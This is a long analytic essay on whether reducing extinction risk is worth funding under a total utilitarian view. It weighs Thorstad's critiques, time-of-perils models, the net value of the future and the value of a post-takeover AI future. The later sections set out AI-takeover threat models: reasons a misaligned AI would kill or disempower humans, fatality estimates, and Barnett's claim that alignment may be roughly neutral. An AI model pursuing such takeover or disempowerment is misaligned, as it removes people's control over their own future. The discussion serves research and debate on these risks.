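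If the risk of extinction is 20% per century for twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving to the safer period that follows. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should go to great lengths to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

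The level of risk in the bottom row would be very hard to achieve. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 (0.01%) over the next century. To get the overall risk that low without reducing the natural risks, humanity would have to remove practically every danger it creates.

But the cut can be worth a lot even if the funder thinks this is unlikely to happen. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.01% next century and a 90% chance that it stays constant, the cut is worth about 20v. If the chance of the fall is only 1%, the cut is worth about 2v, which is still about twenty times its value under constant risk. Thorstad makes a good case that astronomical stakes depend on a time of perils. But a funder who maximises expected value can set those stakes aside only if she is almost certain that there is no such period.

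Grilo objects to the multiplication for a different reason. He thinks that preventing extinction in the next few decades mostly makes slightly better futures more likely, such as one in which the last human dies a little later. He compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars. But the result of his calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that an intervention's effect shrinks exponentially as futures get better.

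In reply, Fin Moorhouse describes a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island who can escape only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. If she survives the week, she can expect to live for decades. Owen Cotton-Barratt likewise points out that averting a death in any period, however short, can add a great deal to life expectancy. Moorhouse is right if the danger to humanity will pass, as it does for the woman on the raft, and Grilo is right if it is permanent.

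### Three corrections to the estimates

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that published estimates go wrong in three ways.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a given period with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Bostrom's 10^-8 has to be a cut in the chance that humanity dies out at any point in the next billion years. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to stay below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. So this seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk would require a huge cut in the risk per century, and most of that would be up to people who are not yet born.

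The criticism is fair if the risk stays constant. But if the risk soon falls almost to zero and stays there, cutting this century's risk cuts the cumulative risk by nearly as much, and Bostrom's multiplication is about right. *Three mistakes* mostly leaves this possibility aside.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything the intervention does not address. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of how often such catastrophes would happen, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also reduces the risk only this century, the cost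 rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, or between $1,800 and $5,000 if the total risk is 1% per century instead. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

The same correction applies to AI. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of his one-in-six risk estimate to misaligned AI. If AI safety work removed all of that risk and the remaining risk of nearly 7% recurred every century, humanity could expect only about fourteen more centuries.

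The last mistake is to confuse how many people a place could hold with how many will live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in many countries the number is well below the two or so needed to keep a population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. MacAskill has used 50 million billion future people as an illustration. With 30 billion, Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in risk is worth 300 lives.

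Some people expect groups with high birth rates to reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too and that children often do not share their parents' views on family size. Others hope technology will make raising children easier, but washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far.

Extrapolating today's birth rates over many centuries is also speculative, and the funder needs to average over all the futures she considers possible. If she gives a 1% chance to a future with 10^16 lives, she should expect at least 10^14 lives, even if the other 99% of outcomes contain none. Thorstad also concedes that digital minds could behave very differently from human families. A digital population programmed to value expansion might well fill much of the space available to it. A totalist counts the wellbeing of such minds,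 if they have any, so the demographic correction applies mainly to futures in which people stay biological.

How fast populations grow still matters if humans settle space. Thorstad uses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that compares spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. If humans settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to grow crowded enough to send out settlers, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.145% per century.

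### Growth and safety together

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's model to many more cases. It works in years instead of centuries and combines four paths for risk with five for value. The risk paths include one where danger returns in a second "great filter" after a period of safety and another where risk gradually declines. In all twenty combinations, the value of reducing risk is finite because the risk never falls to zero.

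This table gives some of his results for cutting the annual risk by 0.01% of its size for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it is now. Capped growth means value rises quickly and then levels off.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Capped growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
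| Two great filters | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If extinction risk and the world's value per year both stay constant, the reduction in risk is worth about four hours of the present world. Assuming only a time of perils, in which risk is high now but falls later, raises that to about three days. Assuming only that value grows cubically raises it to about four months. Under both assumptions, the reduction is worth 54,600 years. A second great filter lowers the value by only about a fifth.

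Muñoz Morán also varies how long the reduction in risk lasts. In a time of perils with constant value, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five. He doubts that many interventions last longer than that, because politics and technology change and because somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later. For example, the next government might repeal a law restricting the computing power available for AI.

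In his time of perils scenario, the risk after the dangerous century is 0.01% per year, or about 1% per century, which is much higher than in the best case in Thorstad's table. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is around one in 10^43. Someone who expects the risk to fall much further would get a far higher value for preventing extinction from the same model.

### Will the danger pass?

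People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Thorstad says they need to give a reason to expect the risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks how much that could reduce the risk, using greater unity as an example. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people. If either began to care about everyone on Earth, the number of people it was protecting would grow less than sevenfold. Even for a country with only 5% of the world's people, the number would grow twentyfold, and the risk needs to fall by a much larger factor.

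The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. He shows that under certain conditions, the best allocation of resources drives the risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but has doubts. Aschenbrenner's model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the main worries are about technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth. And countries may spend much less on safety than they should, because each would rather let the others pay.

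Settling space would protect humanity against disasters that strike one planet at a time, such as asteroid impacts, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit Earth and Mars in quick succession. But natural disasters make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate, and a superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach a few colonists on Mars. Colonies many light years apart would have more warning, but they are probably millennia away, and humanity would probably not survive a time of perils that lasted that long.

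The argument from AI matters most to the funder, and *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) examines it for Rethink Priorities. If people build a powerful AI that shares their goals, it could stop anyone from releasing a misaligned one, defend against engineered pandemics and help humanity spread beyond Earth. The danger, most of which comes from AI itself, could then end within decades. Thorstad's main arguments against a time of perils do not address this possibility. *High risk, low reward* sets it aside in a footnote as too complicated for the space available.

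Bernard lists 18 premises that the argument may need. The AI must be capable enough to deal with every other serious risk, including ones nobody has thought of. It must hold off misaligned rivals, keep its own goals indefinitely, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Preventing every engineered pandemic might take more surveillance than people would accept. Bernard does not assign a probability to each premise, but he thinks that anyone who relies on this argument alone should be prepared to act on a chance below 1%.

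That seems too low for the funder's purposes. Several of the 18 premises are about whether AI is dangerous now, two are moral views she already holds, and others are about whether the future will be good. Only five are about whether aligned AI would bring lasting safety. If each of those five has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about a third. At 50% each, the chance is about 3%. Even then, the two-point cut in this century's risk would be worth about 6v if safety meant a risk of 0.01% per century. These percentages are illustrations, and a sceptic could reasonably choose lower ones.

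### Astronomical stakes and merely large ones

Preventing extinction has astronomical value only if extinction risk falls within a few centuries to well below 1% per century and stays there for a very long time. The surviving civilisation also has to remain large and preferably grow, which probably means settling space or creating digital minds with good lives. A modest chance of meeting both conditions is enough for someone who maximises expected value, but a funder who won't base her decisions on small chances of enormous gains would need more confidence.

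Even if the danger never passes, preventing extinction is worth much more to a totalist than to someone who counts only people now alive. If the population stays at eight billion, the same two-point cut in a constant risk of 20% is worth 0.1v, or 80 billion years of life. By Lewis's figures, people now alive would gain about 5 billion of those years, a sixteenth of the total. If only 30 billion more people will ever be born, raising the chance that they get to live by two points is still worth 600 million lives.

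If extinction risk is high in later centuries, work that prevents extinction and work that improves the far future both lose value, because both depend on someone being there to benefit. The funder would then lose less in absolute terms by applying the screen, though not necessarily a smaller share of what her money could achieve. But effects on people alive now and on the next few generations would make up much more of the total value, so a grant that did little for them would be harder to justify.

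## Whether humanity's survival is good on balance for a totalist

The estimates so far assume that the people who live because humanity survives will have good lives. If the future held more suffering than happiness, F would be negative, and the same multiplication would make preventing extinction enormously bad. So the funder loses by giving up extinction work only if F is positive, and how much she loses depends on the size of F in the worlds where her work would have prevented extinction.

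Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the most detailed case for a positive F in their 2018 essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Like the funder, they take the total view. They also assume that nearly all the value at stake lies in futures where humanity or its successors settle space. A totalist can reject the moral objections to their case, but she has to answer the objections about what the future will be like.

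### Extending the present into space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that humanity spreads through space much as it is now. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. When researchers asked Americans how they felt at various moments, happiness averaged 65 out of 100, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of American deaths. These figures are moderate evidence at best, because people with miserable lives may carry on out of fear of death or to avoid hurting their families, and large surveys often leave out prisons and psychiatric hospitals.

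Humans are also a tiny minority of animals. For each person alive there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. By the essay's figures, 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. Most small wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully.

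The result depends on how much each animal counts. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. If a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, one human counts as much as a million insects under the first rule but only a thousand under the second. Other guesses in the model, such as how many insects there will be per person, can also change whether the future is good or bad. Accepting the total view doesn't settle any of this, because a funder who adds up wellbeing still has to estimate how much of it an insect has.

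They expect farmed animals to become less important as moral concern widens and substitutes for meat improve. But someone in 1921 who correctly predicted the moral progress of the next hundred years would probably have missed factory farming. People could make the same mistake with sentient software, which would be even harder to sympathise with than chickens.

Small chances of spreading wildlife matter too. If there is one chance in a million that our successors will fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, the expected addition is as large as all the wildlife on Earth. If wild lives are mostly bad, this addition would cancel the gain from ending all wild animal suffering here for the same length of time.

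Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about a future in which humanity stays on Earth. People have mainly affected wild animals by reducing their numbers, which is good if those animals' lives are bad, and people may one day learn to help the animals that remain. The kind of extinction therefore matters, because a pandemic that killed only humans would leave wild animals with nobody to help them, while a disaster that killed everything would end their suffering along with any happiness they had.

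They conclude that this extrapolation leaves it unclear whether the future will be good or bad on balance. The extrapolation is also a poor guide to a civilisation that can cross interstellar space, because such a civilisation will probably differ from ours in almost every way.

### What powerful successors would want

They think a better guide is what people or machines with the power to reshape whole planets would want to do for others. Such people or machines might want what we would want after long reflection, or they might care about things that leave us indifferent. They are much less likely to want exactly the opposite of what we want, because very few of the countless possible goals are the reverse of ours.

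Indifference can still do terrible harm. Factory farming exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer. A future civilisation might likewise ignore the feelings of sentient programs it used as tools. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see some reason for hope even then. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal loses more potential offspring from a fatal injury than it could gain from any one meal. Designed minds need not have this bias, and slight concern from their makers might be enough to give them good lives.

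Deliberate efforts to create happiness or suffering could matter far more than these side effects. Per unit of energy, the happiness of a mind designed to be as happy as possible would probably far exceed the happiness or suffering of a mind designed for work. If many more agents want to create happy minds than miserable ones, the future could be good on average even though most possible futures are worth little.

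The essay illustrates this with made-up numbers. On a view that values happiness as well as the absence of suffering, space settlement is worth 100 if good agents control it and −5 if indifferent ones do. The future is then worth having if good agents have more than about a 5% chance of being in control. On a suffering-focused view, the values are −10 and −100, so settlement is bad whoever controls it.

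Some critics object to that figure of 100 on moral grounds, because the total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any world of blissful people, the total view ranks as better some world in which a huge population lives in agony, provided that world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Other critics say they would refuse a week of the worst possible torture whatever happiness they were offered in return, and infer that no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering. The funder can reject both objections, because accepting either would mean giving up the total view. But she still needs to know how intense the worst suffering is compared with the greatest happiness, and if agony is far more intense, she has to give it correspondingly more weight.

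The empirical objections are harder to dismiss. One is that a good life needs many things at once, such as friendship, understanding and contact with reality, while a terrible life needs only pain. Many people who would refuse to live in a machine that gave them pleasant experiences believe something like this. If they are right, bad futures are easier to produce than good ones. Suppose the future under indifferent agents is worth −50 instead of −5. The future is then worth having only if good agents have more than a one in three chance of being in control. A totalist who thinks wellbeing is just pleasure minus pain has less reason to worry about this.

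Competition might also favour whichever values spread best, whether or not they make anyone happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that competition will favour patience more than selfishness, because altruists who plan far ahead will see that they need resources and compete for them as hard as anyone else. But a dictator who expected to live for thousands of years would also be patient, as would an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. A regime that took control early could also preserve its moral blind spots for as long as it lasted.

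Powerful agents also may not cooperate, even when all of them would gain by it. Some might make the kind of threats Gloor fears. The essay argues that such conflicts would use few resources because everyone loses from them. That is plausible for a well-coordinated civilisation, but whether civilisation will be well coordinated is much of what is in dispute.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space looks good on a majority of views that care about wellbeing, but not an overwhelming majority. This seems about right for a totalist. She counts the best futures in full, so they can outweigh many bad ones, but she has no good evidence about how likely the best futures are.

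### Changing course and helping others

Our descendants might be able to stop settling space if they realised it was a mistake. The essay gives this possibility little weight because descendants wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space well anyway.

Survivors could also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about on reflection, and that if so, a quarter of altruistic spending would go towards reducing their suffering. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would share as on goals opposed to ours. On these guesses, someone who counts only suffering would expect future agents to relieve about twice as much suffering as they create.

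By the same arithmetic, the balance reverses if the ratio is below about 21 to 1, and nobody knows the ratio well enough to rule that out. This matters much less to a totalist, because she also counts the happiness that altruistic spending creates. Even at 10 to 1, she would expect about ten units of good for every unit of deliberate harm.

### Benefits besides survival

Projects that reduce extinction risk often prevent lesser catastrophes too. Gloor counts this in their favour, because survivors might rebuild with worse values and might race to develop AI in a poorer, more hostile world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes adds half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. Work against extinction also often encourages countries to cooperate, which makes other disasters less likely.

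These benefits add little to the case for preventing AI takeover, because misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to leave a damaged civilisation behind. The essay therefore excludes AI from this part of the argument, and its claim that reducing extinction risk is "robustly positive" covers only other causes of extinction. For AI, it relies instead on the point that a misaligned AI would probably settle space itself, so human survival has to be compared with that outcome.

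The extra benefits do apply to preventing AI-designed pandemics, which the narrow screen drops when the aim is to prevent extinction. But the screen still lets the funder pay directly for international cooperation or protection against ordinary pandemics, within the limits of her AI safety budget. So these benefits add more to the value of the disputed work than to the loss from dropping it.

### Which worlds a rescue saves

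Even if the future is good on average, the futures saved by preventing extinction may be worse than average. Work to prevent a catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where one was coming, and a civilisation that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways. Phil Trammell discussed this selection effect in a 2018 post, *Which World Gets Saved*, and MacAskill gives a worked example in *Supplement* (2026).

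Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are an F of 10% and a risk of 20%. Now suppose the funder learns that a catastrophe would have happened if her work had not prevented it. The probability that she lives in the badly run world is

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

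and the expected value of the future she has saved is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Raising S by one percentage point is therefore worth only about a fifth of the value calculated from the average F of 10%. The drop is slightly larger when F is averaged over only the worlds that survive, as the formula requires. More of those worlds are well run, so their average F is about 12%, and the value of a rescue falls by a factor of six.

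The size of the effect depends on how strongly risk correlates with bad government. If the two states had F values of 12% and 8%, with risks of 15% and 25%, a successful rescue would lower expected F only from 10% to 9.5%. MacAskill offers his figures as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real relationship.

The size of the drop also depends on the kind of work. It is fivefold for a project that removes the same fraction of the risk in both states, because most of the risk removed is in the badly run state. A project that cut the risk by one percentage point in each state would save futures worth 10% on average, so there would be no drop. Some alignment research might be closer to the second case, because a safety technique is useless if developers ignore it, and careful developers are probably more common in well-run worlds.

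In the other direction, MacAskill notes that dangerous worlds may also be more prone to threats and astronomical suffering, so F could be negative in the worlds a rescue saves even if it is positive overall. In his example, a successful rescue would make things worse on average if F were even slightly below −1.1% in the badly run state and high enough in the well-run state to keep the average at 10%. The survivors would also probably face more danger later, because a world that has just avoided one catastrophe is likely to have a high risk every year.

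MacAskill also gives an argument that a rescue could be worth more than average. Nobody knows how much capability an AI can get from a given amount of computation. If it can get a great deal, AI will become dangerous faster, which makes takeover more likely. But the same efficiency would let a surviving civilisation create more value with its computers. So if the funder's work prevents a takeover, she should think it more likely that computation can achieve a lot, and raise her estimate of F. MacAskill thinks the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, mainly because he is unsure how closely efficiency is related to either danger or value, but he accepts that this is debatable.

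### A totalist who dislikes risk

The total view ranks outcomes but includes no rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. Most totalists maximise expected value. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that they need not, and that a moderately risk-averse totalist may have reason to prefer extinction.

He describes a birdwatcher who can visit one reserve and certainly see 49 new species, or visit another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this choice. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives each one the weight

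R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

where R turns a probability into another number between 0 and 1. If R(x) = x, these weights are just the probabilities. If R(x) = x^k and k is greater than 1, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones get less. At k = 1.5, an even chance of seeing 100 species is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy life. The last column follows from his formula, with k = 1.5.

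| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it gets only about a fifth of the weight. Suppose a donation reduces the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Its expected value is about a billion years of very happy life, but someone with these weights should think it does harm. Pettigrew finds that, for such a person, a donation that made a painless extinction more likely would be better than doing nothing. He takes no position on what to conclude from this, but expects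 many people to see it as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or consequentialism.

Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who don't mind risk. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, and their leader has to decide for all of them whether to go on. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who might cause serious harm to others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so a funder choosing on behalf of future generations should perhaps be risk-averse too.

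His result depends little on the chance of extinction but is sensitive to other inputs. At k = 1.5, it no longer holds if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad. The probability of the happy future matters even more. Suppose the happy future has a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, which keeps the ratio at a hundred to one. By the same formula, preventing extinction is then good unless k is above about 3, and someone that cautious would prefer 13 species for certain to a 50% chance of 100. So the argument works only if a very good future is extremely unlikely or the funder is very averse to risk.

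A totalist who maximises expected value can reject the argument at its first step, as long as she also rejects the principle about the climbers. A risk-averse totalist has more reason to fund work that makes miserable futures less likely, and most of that work passes the screen.

### The effect on the disputed work

The table sorts these considerations by what they do to the value of preventing extinction for a totalist.

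| Consideration | Effect on its value | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral priority for suffering | None | Whether she keeps the total view |
| Animals and sentient software | Shrinks or reverses it | How much they feel, how people treat them and how far they spread |
| What successors would want | Usually leaves it positive | The chance that they deliberately create good lives |
| Complex requirements for a good life | Shrinks it, and could reverse it | What wellbeing consists of |
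| Changing course and helping others | Adds a little | How altruistic our successors are |
| Preventing lesser catastrophes | Adds to biosecurity, but little to work on AI takeover | Whether she could get the same benefits from robust work |
| Selection of badly run worlds | Shrinks it, perhaps fivefold, and could reverse it | How closely danger goes with bad government, and where the work reduces risk |
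| Aversion to risk | None if she maximises expected value, but could otherwise reverse it | How cautious she is, and how likely a very good future is |

A lower F reduces the value of the disputed work without directly reducing the value of work that improves the future, because a small increase in S is worth that increase times F, while a small increase in F is worth that increase times S. In the invented example from the start, the disputed work raised S by one percentage point and the robust work added 0.0008 to the value of the future. The disputed work is the better choice only if the futures it saves are worth more than 8% of the best feasible one. At MacAskill's illustrative 1.9%, the funder would choose the robust work anyway, so she would lose nothing by applying the screen.

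## What the future would be worth after an AI takeover

Preventing a catastrophe gains the whole of F only if the catastrophe would have left nothing in our place. An asteroid that sterilised Earth might do that, but an AI that killed or displaced humanity would still exist and, if Gloor is right about its goals, would probably go on to use the resources of space. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, points out that a utilitarian therefore has to compare a human civilisation with an AI civilisation instead of with an empty universe. So the funder needs to estimate the value of the AI's future as well as ours.

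### Hutchinson and MacAskill on extinction

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (May 2026) observed that many of her fellow longtermists had turned to other risks, such as a few people using AI to seize extreme power. This puzzled her because most attempts to influence the distant future lose their effect, often within years, whereas human extinction looks permanent.

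She found some good reasons for it. AI models understand human goals better than many people had expected. AI has advanced gradually but quickly, which gives ambitious people time to plan a seizure of power but may not give governments time to adapt. And the US federal government seems unusually opposed to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers. She now gives risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly following fashion.

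MacAskill replied that AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He thinks that in essentially all worlds where AI disempowers humanity, the AI still settles space. Even if a pandemic killed every human, another technological species would probably evolve. He therefore thinks there is a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully change the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation, or a somewhat lower chance if the change has to be predictable.

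MacAskill also thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, there is a better than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or more, that humans will still exist after 2100. Sustaining all of present civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and keeping the species alive would take far less. A superintelligence would not need to kill everyone to hold power, so humans would survive if a tiny fraction of AIs cared a tiny amount about keeping some of them. The motive could be nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise made to human allies. He thinks that in most of these scenarios people would feel fine about losing control.

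Several readers disagreed. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction. Linch mostly sided with MacAskill but thought a takeover would probably kill either under 5% of people or over 95%. Jari asked whether the figure of under 1% allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), which someone might create before AI is advanced enough to carry on without us. Jari's objection is a good one, because MacAskill's reasons do not cover a disaster that kills most complex life before AI reaches that point.

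Ben Millwood questioned Hutchinson's starting point. If settling space ends the time of perils by putting colonies out of one another's reach, the same distances might preserve the settlers' ideas and institutions. People alive today could then make other things permanent besides survival.

### Whether humans would survive

The argument that a takeover would kill everyone assumes the AI is indifferent to us. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it soon, gives several reasons why such an AI would kill us in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Plants and animals contain energy the AI could use to expand faster. If it enclosed the sun to collect solar power, Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them would be safer than watching them. An AI that liked humans might keep us alive, as we keep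 some horses we no longer need because we like them. But Soares thinks making a superintelligence care even slightly about us is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

Christiano replied that killing us would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a faint preference for or against our survival would matter more to the AI than that. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on many causes they barely care about. Christiano still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. AIs at war with one another might grab whatever they could, since a few days' lead could decide the war, and a fairly weak AI might have to kill people to win.

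In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chance that a takeover would kill everyone by adding up the possible causes. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or caught in an industrial race. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and saves us. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%. He adds about four percentage points for AIs that want people dead and about five for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of about 25%. He expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now alive.

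One reader accepted most of this reasoning but gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about us even a little. Greenblatt agrees that completely indifferent AIs would end up killing everyone, so the reader's figure implies at least an 85% chance of extinction. They disagree mainly about whether a misaligned AI would care slightly about the people who made it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might be enough to create that concern, but nobody can yet test this on a superintelligence.

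### What the risk estimates measure

Published estimates of AI risk often cover different outcomes. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) compares advanced AI with precedents such as the rise of human intelligence and the growth of corporations. Depending on how the precedents are combined, the average probability of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is roughly 0.03% to 4%. The average for AI gaining control of the resources humans now hold is roughly 16% to 26%. These estimates are starting points, and they predate the newest AI systems.

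| Source | What the estimate is of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, May 2026 | Chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars | Under 1% |
| MacAskill, May 2026 | Chance that humans exist after 2100, if AI disempowers them | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more |
| MacAskill, April 2026 | Chance of an event by 2100 that locks in a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value | 1% to 35% |
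| Greenblatt, 2025 | Chance that a misaligned AI takeover kills every human within 300 years, if it happens | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Expected share of people now alive who die, if misaligned AIs take over | About 50% |

None of the figures in the table is a probability of takeover. Suppose that probability is 10%, the same as Ord's older estimate for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. Greenblatt's figure would then imply a 2.5% chance of extinction through takeover, and MacAskill's 80% would imply at most 2% by 2100. A funder who used 2.5% or 2% as the risk of takeover would understate it by a factor of four or five.

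Human survival matters enormously to people now alive, but it may hardly affect a total utilitarian's estimate of the long-run future's value. If AIs left ten billion people on Earth and took everything else, that value would depend almost entirely on what the AIs did with the rest. Greenblatt likewise thinks that, on typical worldviews, moving from a 10% to a 90% chance of extinction given takeover should probably not change anyone's plans much.

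### The quantity R

Let R be the expected value of the future after an AI takeover, on the same scale as F. If the chance of takeover is t and no other catastrophe happens, the expected value of the future is

(1 − t)F + tR

Reducing t therefore adds F − R per unit of probability. The table uses MacAskill's illustrative value of 0.1 for F, and the values of R are also illustrative.

| R | F − R | Gain from cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point |
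|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

If R is higher than F, preventing a takeover makes the long-run future worse by the totalist's own standard.

F here is the value of the future if there is no takeover. On Forethought's narrow definition of existential catastrophe, a post-takeover future worth 0.05 counts as survival, so preventing it would raise Forethought's F instead of S. MacAskill says he does not want to strengthen the case for work on flourishing merely by reclassifying work against takeover. The gain from preventing takeover is F − R under either classification.

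### The case for a value near zero

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect R to be close to zero. In *Losing the Future*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI enclosing stars across thousands of light years to power its projects, with nobody to enjoy any of it. An AI that wanted as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would need a great deal of computation, but probably little or no consciousness. The chess computer Deep Blue played very well without feeling pleasure or pain. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the most efficient kinds of thought don't require consciousness. If so, an AI would stay conscious only if it valued consciousness.

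They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower. They call these estimates guesses and say they would not be shocked to be wrong.

A totalist can't conclude from these guesses that R is zero, because she has to count unlikely futures too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much pleasure as possible forever, would be a tragedy compared with a more varied future. But a totalist who thinks wellbeing is just pleasure minus pain might consider this close to the best feasible future. If she gave it a 10% chance and thought every other AI future worthless, R would be about 0.1, as high as F. If she gave it a 2% chance, R would be about 0.02, and preventing takeover would be worth 0.08 per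 unit of probability. A totalist who thinks a good life also needs friendship and understanding would put R much lower.

### The case for substantial value

Barnett argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a future run by humans. Utilitarianism does not favour human preferences over anyone else's, so an AI's satisfaction at making paperclips could count as much as a person's satisfaction at owning a luxury watch. For a utilitarian who counts only experiences, the AI would have to be conscious, and Barnett thinks it may well be. Octopuses and humans are widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both, it is probably not a rare accident. Most scientific theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process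 information in the same way.

Misaligned AIs may also have partly human values, because they learn from human writing. And humans can't be relied on to promote what the total view values. Few people are total utilitarians, most want to preserve wild nature however much the animals in it suffer, and Barnett expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves. He concludes that alignment could be good or bad on the total view and is plausibly about neutral. This means R might be about as high as F. He still supports alignment research, because it would benefit people now alive.

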